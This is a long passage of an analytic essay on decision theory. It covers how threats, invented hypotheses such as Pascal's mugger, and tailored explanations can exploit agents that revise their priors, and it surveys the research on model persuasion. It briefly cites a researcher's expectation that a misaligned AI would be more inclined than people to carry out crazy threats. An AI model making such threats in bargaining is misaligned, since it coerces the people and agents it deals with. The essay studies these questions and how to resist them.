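Crash counts from a road where most people yield will mislead Alice, because they include drivers who make threats in response to that yielding. She would do better to find out how drivers treat people known for never giving way. She can use this evidence only if she knew it early enough. Macé and colleagues define "time 0" as the point from which the agent decides to go updateless, which in their example is the start of the game. Alice's reconstructed prior has to leave out the dare, but it can draw on what she knew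 before she set off.

That gives threateners a reason to become notorious before time 0, so that their victims take them as given. Alice could protect herself by choosing an earlier time 0, but she would then be planning with less knowledge of everything else too.

A threatener could also target the principles Alice uses to set priors. Jesse Clifton explains in a forum comment, collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, that the original idea of open-mindedness covered two ways of revising a prior. An agent might become aware of a new possibility, or it might do some "philosophy" and change its mind about how to set priors. A threatener who can't make locked steering more common could still try to persuade Alice to give equal probability to every type of driver she can name. If she can name two types, that would set q to 1/2.

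The right estimate will differ between populations. In an exchange with Clifton about bargaining between AI systems, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expected people to be less inclined than a misaligned AI to carry out crazy threats. He offered no data, but if he is right, an agent that based q on its dealings with people could set it much too low.

### What a revocable commitment gives up

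Dagon, the commenter who doubted the value of revocable commitments, started with ordinary Chicken. Alice believes, at odds better than 1,000 to 1, that she is moving first against a rational opponent, so she commits to daring. If she can revoke the commitment and her opponent commits in the meantime, she is better off swerving. But she would have done better still if her opponent had known her commitment was firm. Dagon allowed that revocable commitments might be useful in other games, such as ones where the players gain from compromise, or where both discover that they committed before learning of the other's commitment and one of them has to give way.

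Macé and colleagues disputed that this counts as giving up value, but they agreed with Dagon that a player can rationally make a commitment, with no reason at the time not to, and regret it later. Regret alone is therefore a weak argument for letting Alice change her mind. If she meets a crazy driver, she will regret her policy of always daring, even if q is 1 in 1,000 and the policy was a good one.

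Dagon advised estimating the mix of opponents, including how they will react to one's strategy, and then committing or not according to expected value. With this approach, no special mechanism for revising commitments would be needed. Dagon is right to include reactions, which are the reason q matters rather than the number of locked wheels Alice happens to see. But she can't include a type of driver she has never thought of in her first estimate, so the advice doesn't cover what she should do when she thinks of one later.

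How much Alice loses by being able to revoke her commitment depends on her estimates. In the example with 4 truly crazy drivers in 100, an Alice who reconsiders and yields does worse by 60 per 100 encounters than one who can't reconsider. An Alice who reconsiders and puts q at 4% loses nothing extra, because she keeps daring and the normal drivers foresee it. Another commenter remarked that such an agent just does what it would have committed to under some reconstructed prior, without really committing its future self to anything, and compared this approach to Chris Meacham's in "Binding and Its Consequences". The Alice who keeps daring is physically able to swerve, but she deters a predictor because he can tell she won't. Dagon's objection has more force when the other driver is a poor predictor, since a locked steering wheel is much easier to check than somebody's prior.

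Near the end of the exchange, Dagon hinted at a middle course, in which Alice's policy would yield to a crazy opponent but a normal opponent would still treat it as a commitment. That would be ideal if Alice could tell the two kinds of opponent apart. She would have to find out whether a driver who locked the steering would also have locked it against somebody who never yields, and drivers who wouldn't have have every reason to hide that.

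### Commitments with conditions attached

In a separate exchange with Kokotajlo, Clifton proposed a commitment that an agent could make early while continuing to learn. The agent would promise that when it meets a bargaining partner, the two will agree on a model of the world by some protocol and then divide the gains using a standard formula, such as the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Two drivers with this arrangement would settle on a value of q together, so neither would need to make threats to change the other's estimate.

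Kokotajlo thought this might be reasonable but had many questions about the details. Some agents might be perfectly cooperative and still not want to agree on a model. He also said he was "still feeling burned" by commitments that had seemed good to him but turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

Clifton agreed that the details were unclear and suggested an escape clause. The agent would follow the protocol unless its counterparty offered reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that generates and scrutinises arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea as long as the module was neither a coward nor a bully. He wanted it to reason about universal principles and Schelling points (solutions that people converge on without talking because they stand out) rather than about which action has the best expected outcome given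 the agent's current beliefs.

A module like that would not respond to a driver's announcement that he has locked his steering, because the announcement changes the expected outcomes and appeals to no principle. It would also depart from the open-minded rule, which chooses policies by their expected value under the revised prior. If a fifth of drivers really would dare whatever Alice did, and her module did not account for the danger, she would lose 2 per encounter instead of 1, all of it in crashes with those drivers.

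## Inventing a hypothesis: Pascal's mugger and the weight of what is merely mentioned

A driver who locks his steering risks a crash, and Alice can at least look at the lock. A counterparty loses nothing by inventing a possibility, yet the agent may have to give the story some probability because it can't show that the story is false. The damage then depends on the stakes in the story and on how much probability the agent gives to a story just because somebody told it.

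### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. With only three arrows, the number is already an exponential tower of threes more than 7.6 trillion layers high, and the fourth makes it incomparably larger.

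Yudkowsky worried about reasoners that use a Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. A very short program can specify a gigantic number, so a story's stakes can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to follow the calculation would pay the stranger, whom a person would dismiss.

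*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with a promise instead of a threat, and with numbers that are easy to follow. Pascal values happy days linearly and without limit, so 2,000 of them are worth twice as much to him as 1,000. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to come back tomorrow with ten times the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

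The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite amount of happy life. He asks how likely he is to deliver on any promise, however extravagant, and Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days in return, so the expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, compared with the one day Pascal would give up. Pascal can find no mistake in this and hands over the wallet.

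Pascal loses because he names his probability before the mugger names the promise. He had been willing to lower the probability as the promise grew, but he gave that up when he agreed to a single figure for every promise. The mugger can then raise the stakes, without becoming any more believable, until even a tiny probability is enough. Raising the stakes worked the same way in Chicken, where a worse crash lowered the probability at which Alice should yield.

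### A ceiling on utility

If the value of happy life to Pascal had a fixed ceiling, the mugger could not make his offer arbitrarily valuable by promising more of it. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, Pascal would keep his wallet if the ceiling were below the value of 10 quadrillion happy days.

A mathematical argument supports bounding utility. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under priors of roughly the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. If utility is unbounded, one can construct a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum that should give an act's expected utility never settles on a value. The agent then has no expected utilities to compare, even if it never meets a mugger.

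But a ceiling has a drawback, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows. Suppose a raffle gives a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the prize so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves 999 looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand changes in all, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who approved of every change should prefer this raffle to the first one. But an agent close enough to its ceiling would rather keep the extra 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, so it has to reject at least one of the improvements.

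Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is general. Under any theory of risky choice, an agent must either sometimes refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, prefer a minuscule chance of something vast to any sure thing, or reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The mugger exploits agents of the second kind.

Some people would rather keep unbounded utility and ignore every outcome whose probability falls below a cutoff. The answer then depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an even chance of ten happy years can also be described as a tiny chance of each of very many slightly different happy decades, and an agent that ignored them all would see no value in the offer. They suggest fixing this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the distribution, except to break ties, but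 they find that approach implausibly timid too.

Neither a ceiling nor a cutoff helps against a lie about ordinary stakes and probabilities. Alice stands to lose 10 in a crash, which is well below any sensible ceiling, and if a counterparty gets her to assign crazy drivers a 20% chance, that probability is too high for a cutoff to exclude.

### Probabilities that fall as the promise grows

Pascal might go back to his first instinct and believe bigger promises less. Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue this way in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. Their Pascal makes the probability depend on the size of the promise, putting the chance of receiving x promised days at 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The expected gain is then less than a millionth of a day, whatever x the mugger names.

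The mugger answers by telling Pascal about his Boss. He says that for any number of days x he might offer, she has arranged for 2ˣ colleagues to silently promise the same number. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would offer x days with probability 1/2ˣ, and the 2ˣ colleagues exactly cancel that factor. This leaves an endless series whose terms approach one millionth, so their sum is infinite. Pascal gives the story about the Boss a probability of 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite sum divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

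Pascal can escape by choosing a function that falls exponentially. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, since Pascal was content with the first function until it went against him. Open-mindedness provides a partial reply, because Pascal had never thought of the Boss when he chose his function, and an open-minded agent should reconsider a prior after hearing of something new. But he is supposed to adopt the prior he should have had at the outset, and he can't identify that prior by asking which one lets him keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal admits that he has no independent idea of what the function should look like.

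A function can also fall too steeply. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5. If someone gives this a probability smaller than one in a googolplex, no evidence a person could collect would change their mind, and they should still think it a hoax after the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Yudkowsky saw no better candidate than the usual penalty for complexity combined with a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, which lowers the probability of having a large impact in proportion to the size of the impact. The number of lives then cancels out, and the mugger matters only in proportion to the evidence he can show. Yudkowsky admitted that he found this an odd state of mind.

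### Muggers on the other side

The traditional objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including some who reward atheists. Hiller and Hasan raise the same objection to the mugger. In their version, a stranger steps into the alley and asks the mugger to suppose that somebody else will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing to pay. If that is as likely as the mugger's story, the two possibilities cancel out and Pascal keeps his money.

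They argue that the mugger gets Pascal to consider a remote possibility that favors one choice, but not the mirror-image possibility that favors the other. The remedy is therefore for Pascal to become aware of more possibilities. They don't think he should ignore probabilities just because they are small. He should still step back from a man who might hit him, because stepping back makes the blow less likely.

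Yudkowsky had considered cancellation in 2007 and thought it too fragile, because the stakes magnify any difference between the two probabilities. With Bostrom's numbers, a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ is worth one day, which is what the wallet is worth. For cancellation to work, the probability of the mirror image must therefore be within 1% of the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a reason to expect a mismatch, namely that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

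Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's request for a wallet is, if anything, evidence that he lacks the powers he claims, since a being with such powers would hardly need one. That seems right, and it would be enough reason to refuse him. But Pascal's refusal would then depend on a tiny shift in the odds of something fantastic, and the next mugger would only have to reverse that shift to get the wallet.

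The method works better where the stakes are modest. Suppose somebody tells Alice about drivers who dare whatever she does. She can also imagine a driver who rams anyone with a policy of yielding and swerves for everybody else. If both kinds of driver were equally probable, they would cancel out and she would be right to keep daring. But she knows of reasons why a driver might be stubborn, such as pride or a broken steering column, and of none why he would ram only those who yield. To compare the two, she has to look for support that doesn't come from the speaker.

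### Planning for muggers

Commitment protects agents from blackmail, and in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal tries it against muggers by making a binding plan for the next day with his friend Arnauld. At first this doesn't help. If every possible mugger makes an offer that is worth taking by the probabilities Pascal would have when they meet, then the best plan made in advance is to accept them all.

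Arnauld's better idea is to allow for mistakes in Pascal's guesses. Suppose a mugger's true chance of being honest is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, equally often. Pascal can't tell which, so he guesses at random, and each mugger offers him one and a half times what seems fair given his guess. When Pascal guesses high, the offer is worth about 0.75 of a day on average, less than the one day a fair offer would be worth, so he should plan to refuse it. When he guesses low, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth more than 7,500 days on average. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest.

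In a more realistic model, Pascal's errors are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, and he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. He would then refuse an offer of a hundred times the fair return but accept one of a thousand times. As Russell shows, the correction is always finite, so a large enough offer will always outweigh it.

Deterrence has the same problem. Arnauld says a gang of muggers preys on people like Pascal. Suppose one mugger offers an expected 100 days, and a policy of paying attracts 150 more who certainly have no powers. Paying all of them would cost Pascal wallets worth 151 days for an expected gain of 100, so he should refuse. But if the first mugger adds a zero to his promise, the expected gain becomes 1,000 days, and Pascal should pay them all.

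### What a mention is worth

So far Pascal has chosen to give the mugger's claim a tiny probability. Many fabrications work without a huge stake because the listener gives them far too much weight from the start. Whether the listener does so depends on the rule for assigning a prior to a newly mentioned hypothesis.

The principle of indifference divides probability equally among the hypotheses an agent can name. Alice began with one type of driver, so adding a single crazy type gives it probability 1/2, well above the 1/10 at which she starts to yield. If a counterparty then splits the crazy type into drivers bound by an oath and drivers with locked steering, the crazy types together get 2/3. With k named crazy types, their share is k/(k + 1), or 90% for nine, even though the drivers on the road have not changed.

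Alice could respond by subdividing the normal type into cautious drivers, hurried drivers and so on, but the policy would then depend on who is better at making distinctions. With m normal variants, the crazy share is k/(k + m), so she needs more than nine normal variants for every crazy one to bring that share below 1/10.

Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, defends something close to this reasoning. Someone thinks that Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. If they have no information about how common each view is, Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for them to give all four positions 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. He considers the objection that the two kinds of liberal are mere subcategories, and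 replies that the accepted levels of classification are no guide to how common a view is, partly because getting one's position counted at a higher level can be a shrewd political move. This is a good reason to distrust new categories proposed by an interested party as well as the old ones.

Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed, requires less of the agent. When awareness grows and the agent learns nothing else, the ratios between its probabilities for the old hypotheses should stay the same. If the new hypothesis gets probability z, the agent multiplies each old probability by 1 − z. As Macé and colleagues note, the rule doesn't directly determine z. Alice therefore can't use it to decide whether to give the crazy type a probability of 0.001 or 0.9, and since she started with only one type of driver, she has no ratio to preserve.

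The rule also has counterexamples. In one by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, which Pettigrew retells, you are staying with your friend Bob and hear singing in the shower. You think it is either Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord, with probability 1/2 each, so "it's Bob" and "it's a tenant" are equally probable. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. On one version of reverse Bayesianism, the two propositions must stay equally probable, so the probability that the singer is a second tenant must be zero, even though this is an ordinary hypothesis and the rule is meant to make room for new ones.

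In strategic settings, an opponent may have expanded the list of possibilities on purpose. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), an economic model in which one party can make another aware of new types, mentions the objection that spreading belief over the longer list might then conflict with what the opponent had an incentive to reveal. After a party becomes aware of new types, the model applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types she can't rule out. It also requires her to give some probability to at least some of the new types, a property it calls wariness.

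### Paying newcomers out of a reserve

An agent can set aside some probability, called a catch-all, for whatever it hasn't thought of. This looks like the natural defence against a counterparty who keeps suggesting new possibilities. If Alice has reserved 4% and the probability of every new type has to come out of it, the invented drivers share that 4% and can't reach 10%, however many there are.

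The protection disappears if she decides on the size of the reserve after hearing the story, since that amounts to choosing z. It also fails if she keeps refilling the reserve. Suppose each newcomer takes the whole 4%, and she then scales everything down to set aside another 4%. After one mention the crazy types have 3.84%, after two they have about 7.5%, and after three about 11%, which is enough to make her yield. Refilling is reasonable, because someone who has just been surprised has no reason to think she won't be surprised again.

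A fixed reserve hurts her when the story is true. If a fifth of drivers really are crazy and her rule caps them at 4%, she keeps daring when she would do better to yield. She also has to decide which possibilities the reserve covers. The ones she hasn't thought of include better brakes and other reasons to keep daring, but a counterparty who wants her to yield will mention only those that suit him. If she gives the whole 4% to crazy drivers, she treats his selection as the full list.

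### What betting arguments can settle

Philosophers often defend rules for belief by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money. Pettigrew asks whether such arguments, and parallel ones about accuracy, yield a rule for awareness growth. He examines six that all support conditioning when an agent learns new evidence, but they give different results for awareness growth. Some place no constraint on the new probabilities, some support a weak one, and some imply that the old probabilities mustn't change at all when a new distinction merely subdivides the old possibilities.

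The weak constraint requires an agent's present probabilities to be a weighted average of the ones it might end up with if it follows its plan for responding to awareness growth. An agent that violates this constraint can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. But the constraint rules out very little. Someone who would react absurdly to one new idea can satisfy it by planning an equally absurd reaction, in the opposite direction, to another. If we know only how an agent did react, we can always imagine a plan that makes the reaction acceptable.

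A different betting argument explains why a new possibility is hard to ignore. You give Jan a 1/3 chance each of being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, so you will pay £1 for a bet on each that returns £3 if it wins. If she is one of the three, the bets together break even. Then you realise that she might be a leftist, and if she is, you lose all £3. Your old probabilities therefore expose you to a possible loss with no possible gain, though not to a guaranteed loss. Pettigrew calls this the less compelling sort of betting argument, but he thinks noticing the problem should prompt you to revise your probabilities.

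Any positive probability for "leftist", however small, removes the problem, because the other three probabilities then add up to less than 1 and you will pay less than £3 for the bets. So the argument supports giving a new hypothesis some positive probability, but it doesn't determine whether that should be a millionth or a half. It works equally well for an invented hypothesis, provided you can't rule it out.

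Pettigrew concludes that the stricter rules apply only while the old prior keeps its authority, which it often loses when awareness grows. Typically, you realise that you would have started with different probabilities if you had known of the new possibility. Usually only your views on related questions are affected. Hearing about leftists may upset your views on Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left. This position is close to the open-minded rule, except that Pettigrew thinks no norm determines when a prior loses its authority. A counterparty may therefore gain from telling a story even if the listener barely believes it, since the story can reopen a question the listener had considered closed.

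### Hypotheses that evidence cannot remove

An ordinary Bayesian who gives an invented hypothesis too much weight can recover as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent sometimes can't. The difference appears when, under the hypothesis, the agent is rewarded in one branch of events for what it would do in another. It doesn't appear with Pascal's mugger, who would deliver his reward to the same Pascal who paid. In such cases, planning ahead and deciding on the spot give the same answer, as Russell's Pascal discovered.

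An example is Lizard World, from Demski's defence of open-minded updatelessness, where lizards reward a policy of acting on the latest information. The agent that refuses the coin bet because of this reward knows that it is on Earth. But an updateless agent weighs policies by its prior, so Lizard World keeps its 50% weight whatever the agent learns.

A mugger could adapt the idea by telling his victim that the lizards would have given 10,000 happy days to anyone disposed to hand over a wallet on Earth. Suppose the victim decides the lizards should have had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. An ordinary Bayesian who can see that this is Earth ignores the lizards and keeps the wallet. By an updateless agent's prior, the policy of handing over the wallet gains an average of 10 happy days from the lizards and loses at most one, so the agent hands it over. The reward is tiny by Bostrom's standards,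 but the story works because nothing the victim sees can refute it.

The trick depends on when the agent went updateless. If it already knew by then that it lived on Earth, its prior excludes Lizard World, and the mugger has to use a possibility that was still open, such as the outcome of a later coin toss.

A commenter on Demski's post doubted that this problem was special to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might believe that a god who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and might then avoid apples for a lifetime. The commenter asked why a reasonable prior that prevents this wouldn't also prevent the problem with the lizards.

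Demski accepted that both kinds of agent face the first problem but thought the second problem was harder to treat. An ordinary Bayesian can lower the probability of a strange god in response to evidence, and a preference for simple hypotheses can keep such gods improbable unless something supports them. Its designers can also correct its estimates of value directly. For the lizards, only the prior counts, so neither evidence nor corrected estimates will reduce their influence, and Demski doubted that a preference for simplicity would reliably exclude them. The commenter is still right that a good enough prior would solve both problems, but a prior that somebody has just rebuilt around a stranger's story is unlikely to be good enough.

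### Learning eventually, and hypotheses that ask for too much

Demski also describes a version of the coin game that never ends. The predictor comes back every week, asks for another $100 and explains that he is still using the original coin toss. If it had landed the other way, he would have been giving the agent $10,000 a week. If paying was right the first time, the same calculation makes it right every time, so the updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers who were happy to pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth.

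He proposes letting evidence into the prior after a delay, which he calls eventual learning. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. With a one-year lag, for example, it would plan today from what it knew a year ago. Every observation eventually enters the prior, so the agent stops paying for the old coin and forgets about the lizards. If the lag is long enough, the agent still pays when the predictor tosses a new coin each time, and this behavior is what made updatelessness attractive.

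This would help against invented hypotheses that older evidence already contradicts, but not against those that no evidence will ever support or contradict, such as stories about rewards after death. A counterparty can also still exploit whatever happened during the lag.

Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection to eventual learning. The critic argues that an updateless agent departs from the locally best act only when its prior gives it a good reason, and that eventual learning makes it drop that reason just because time has passed. An agent that learns this way, the critic says, would also have an incentive to turn itself back into a fully updateless one. Demski replies that the critic trusts the prior too much, and that nobody has proved that updateless agents would want to stay as they are. He doesn't fully endorse eventual learning, and uses it mainly to show how easily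 an updateless agent can fail to learn.

His other suggestion, credited partly to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, is to treat the hypotheses in a prior as parties negotiating over a policy. The weight each received would depend on the bargain, so even a fair coin might not count as 50–50. The lizards want influence over how the agent behaves in every other world. A fair settlement might give little to such a "greedy" hypothesis, or might have the agent pay the predictor for a few weeks but not forever.

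Demski calls this hand-wavy and leaves the details as an open problem. If it worked, Alice could discount a story according to how much of her conduct it would determine, which is evidence she has even when she can check nothing else. It would also have the same problem as steep priors, since some hypotheses that would require a great deal of her are true. In the coin game, the agent gets nothing back in the branch where it has to pay, so a strict negotiator there would refuse the ordinary bet as well.

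## Offering a new explanation of known facts

Pascal's mugger asks his victim to believe in powers that nobody has seen. A counterparty can often do better by offering a new explanation of facts the agent already accepts. He doesn't have to forge or hide anything, and the agent can check the explanation against the record. But this check offers limited protection, because the counterparty has also read the record and can choose an explanation that fits it.

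### When a false story fits better

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call offering a new explanation of known facts "model persuasion". A model, in their sense, is a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data in each possible state of the world. The persuader proposes a model, and the receiver compares it with the default model he would otherwise have used.

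Let h be the public data, ω a state of the world and μ₀ the receiver's prior over states. If model m gives the data a probability of π_m(h | ω) in state ω, their overall probability under m is

Pr(h | m, μ₀) = Σ π_m(h | ω) μ₀(ω), summed over all states.

The receiver adopts m if it makes the data at least as probable as his default d does:

Pr(h | m, μ₀) ≥ Pr(h | d, μ₀).

He then updates by Bayes' rule as though m were certainly right.

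In the main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. His default model, which is true in the example, is that all the startups have the same success rate. S successes in K attempts then give an estimate of (S + 1)/(K + 2), so he puts the next startup's chance of success at 4/7, or 57%. A persuader who wants him to invest says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. If the investor accepts this, his estimate rises to 4/5, or 80%.

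The false story also fits the data better. With a single rate, the probability of this exact sequence is 1/60, or 1.7%. If the rate changed after the second startup, the probability is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, which is 1/12, or 8.3%. The data are five times as probable under the false story, so the investor adopts it.

The persuader picked the date of the change after seeing the results. An investor who suspected a change but didn't know when it happened would have to consider all four possible dates. The average probability of the data over those dates is about 3.8%, only 2.3 times the probability under a single rate. The receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory doesn't make this correction, because he doesn't come up with stories himself and doesn't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose among them.

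### Stories that are too good to be true

The test does rule out some stories. In another example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, Pat believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in one if he is at least 50% sure that it is good. Under his default model, 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high past returns, so the probability that a fund has high past returns is 35%. The fund his broker recommends has had high returns, so Pat is now 43% sure that it is good.

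Suppose the broker claims that all good funds have high returns and no bad ones do. Only 20% of funds are good, so high returns would then have a probability of only 20%. This fits worse than Pat's default, so he rejects the claim. The broker has to concede that at least 18.75% of bad funds have high returns too. Pat then accepts the story, becomes 57% sure that the fund is good, and invests.

The limit follows from Bayes' rule. After the receiver hears a story that passes the test, his probability for a state can't exceed its prior probability divided by the probability his default gave the data. This is because a story that explains the data well makes them unsurprising, so they can't change his beliefs very much. For Pat the limit is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. If he had thought that only 10% of funds were good, it would have been 33%, and no story could have persuaded him to invest.

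A default that fits well protects Pat, whether or not it is true. True models often fit badly because the world is noisy. The investor's single-rate model is true but gives the actual sequence a probability of 1.7%. If he is willing to consider any model, rather than only those in which the rate changed at some date, the persuader can raise his estimate to 99%.

More data can make this kind of persuasion easier. Each further result that is open to interpretation lowers the probability of the whole sequence under the true model, which gives the persuader more room to offer an explanation that fits better. Only data whose meaning is settled limit the explanations he can offer.

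Schwartzstein and Sunderam take a real example from the business book *Good to Great*. Its author, Jim Collins, picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then looked for what set them apart. A model in which the companies' average return changed at the start of those 15 years makes 30 years of data eight times as probable as a model with no change. With nearly 20 more years of data, the model with a change does 25% worse than the other. New data can expose a tailored story, but only if the storyteller can't change it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam read Collins's answer to his critics as a new model, in which the companies became great and later stopped being great.

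Persuasion can leave the receiver better off. Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect into what the receiver gains by moving from his default model to the true one and what he loses by moving from the true model to the persuader's. A patient who can't interpret a test result may gain a great deal from a doctor's explanation, even a slanted one. A receiver whose default model is already true gains nothing from the first move and, on average, loses from the second.

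### Two persuaders with opposite aims

A second persuader would not necessarily correct the investor's belief. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that if one persuader wants him to invest, the other wants him not to, and he will consider any model, he ends up at 50%, where he started. Either persuader can answer a model that moves him with one that moves him less and fits the data better. In the best-fitting model, the results were inevitable whatever the entrepreneur's ability, so the data have a probability of 1 and are uninformative about that ability. The investor would have done better to keep his default model, which was true and put him at 57%.

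Likewise, a jury that hears two skilled lawyers explain the evidence reaches the verdict it would have reached without the evidence that was open to interpretation.

An adviser who wants the investor to have accurate beliefs is at a disadvantage if she insists on the true model. A false model leads to the same beliefs and fits 29 times better. If she proposes it, an optimistic persuader can get the investor only to 76%, rather than the 99% he could reach against the true model.

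### Evidence that a worldview excludes

A new explanation can't make a receiver believe in a state they have ruled out, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero however badly the default explanation fits. The persuader has to supply evidence that the receiver thought impossible. Galperti (2019) studies this problem in *Persuasion*. The standard Bayesian framework can't capture it because Bayes' rule gives no answer after an event of probability zero. The receiver therefore needs a new worldview to make sense of the evidence.

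Galperti works out when a persuader should change the listener's worldview and when he should conceal the evidence and exploit the existing one. Suppose an investor is certain that a fund's accounts are honest. A rival broker might show her an invoice that honest accounts could never contain, and she would have to rethink everything she had concluded from them. The fund's own broker would hide the invoice and keep quoting the accounts.

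The normal driver in Chicken does something similar when he dares, because Alice was certain that nobody would dare against a driver who never yields. But this investor had considered fraud and ruled it out, so she could have said beforehand what would change her mind, whereas Alice had never thought of crazy drivers.

### Stories told before the facts arrive

*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that a persuader who doesn't know the facts can also tailor his stories to them, by offering several in advance and letting the facts determine which one the receiver adopts. In one example, a politician wants a voter to regard him as the legitimate president whatever result the authorities announce, so before the election he tells her both that the system is fair and that it is rigged.

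Suppose, for example, that the voter thinks he has a 60% chance of really winning. The authorities announce the real winner 90% of the time in a fair system, but in a rigged one they announce his defeat however people vote.

| Announcement | Its probability if the system is fair | Its probability if it is rigged | Story she adopts | Her belief that he really won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 58% | 0% | Fair | 93% |
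| Defeat | 42% | 100% | Rigged | 60% |

If she had heard only that the system was fair, an announced defeat would have lowered her belief to 14%. A Bayesian's possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present belief. Under the fair story alone, beliefs of 93% and 14%, with probabilities of 58% and 42%, average to 60%. With both stories available, her belief can rise but can't fall. Aina shows that a persuader can choose stories that raise it after every possible announcement. When there are two states and two possible signals, he has the most power over someone with a 50–50 prior, because he can lead her to any belief after either signal. He has less power over someone who has a default model.

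The voter could protect herself by planning her response to both announcements at once, as an agent that chooses a whole policy must. She would then see that she was about to trust the system only if her candidate won. In *The perils of a coherent narrative*, Ispano (2023) considers a receiver with a related safeguard, who adopts a model only if it leaves the overall distribution of news unchanged. A voter who knew that the chance of an announced defeat was 42% would reject the story that the election was rigged, because that story makes an announced defeat certain. This safeguard can also hurt both sides, since Ispano finds that they can benefit when the persuader may offer mutually incoherent models for different news.

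### What people do in experiments

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested model persuasion on pairs of online participants, each with an investor and an adviser. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures for an invented company. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its success rate had changed at the same time. The investor's chance of a bonus depended on estimating the current rate accurately. The adviser sent the investor a message that gave a year for the change, an earlier rate and a current rate. Each adviser was randomly assigned to do best if the investor's estimate was high, low or accurate.

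In one version, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, the advisers had no information that the investors lacked, and everyone knew this. The investors' estimates still moved in the direction their advisers wanted. Advisers who wanted a high estimate overstated the current rate and understated the earlier one, which helped the whole story fit the data.

The same participants then played rounds in which the investor chose between the human adviser's message and one from a computer. When the computer sent the true process, investors chose the adviser's message 49% of the time (a third of the advisers had an incentive to be accurate). In later rounds the computer always gave the true current rate, but paired it with either a well-fitting account of the earlier years or a random one. The well-fitting account made investors 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the adviser's message than the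 random one did.

Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors: disclosing the adviser's incentives, asking investors to write down their own explanation first, and keeping the data from the adviser. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. It is surprising that the second didn't help, because investors who work out an explanation beforehand should start with one that fits the data better, which the adviser's explanation then has to beat. Disclosure made investors more sceptical, but they also discounted truthful messages, which made up about 30% of those from advisers with a reason to mislead.

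In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) ran an experiment without a persuader. Participants saw a signal produced by one of two processes and had to estimate an unknown state. The experimenters told them what each process implied about the state, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each one. In a third of the answers, participants relied entirely on the process that fitted the signal better. In another 12%, they relied entirely on the worse-fitting one, apparently mostly by mistake. In 18%, they combined the two predictions without considering what the signal revealed about which process had produced it. Only 8% of the answers matched Bayes' rule.

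Some participants saw the same pair of processes twice, with different signals. In half of these cases, their two answers were both above the prior or both below it, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Relying on the better-fitting process was still the most common approach when the experimenters added a third model that gave the Bayesian answer.

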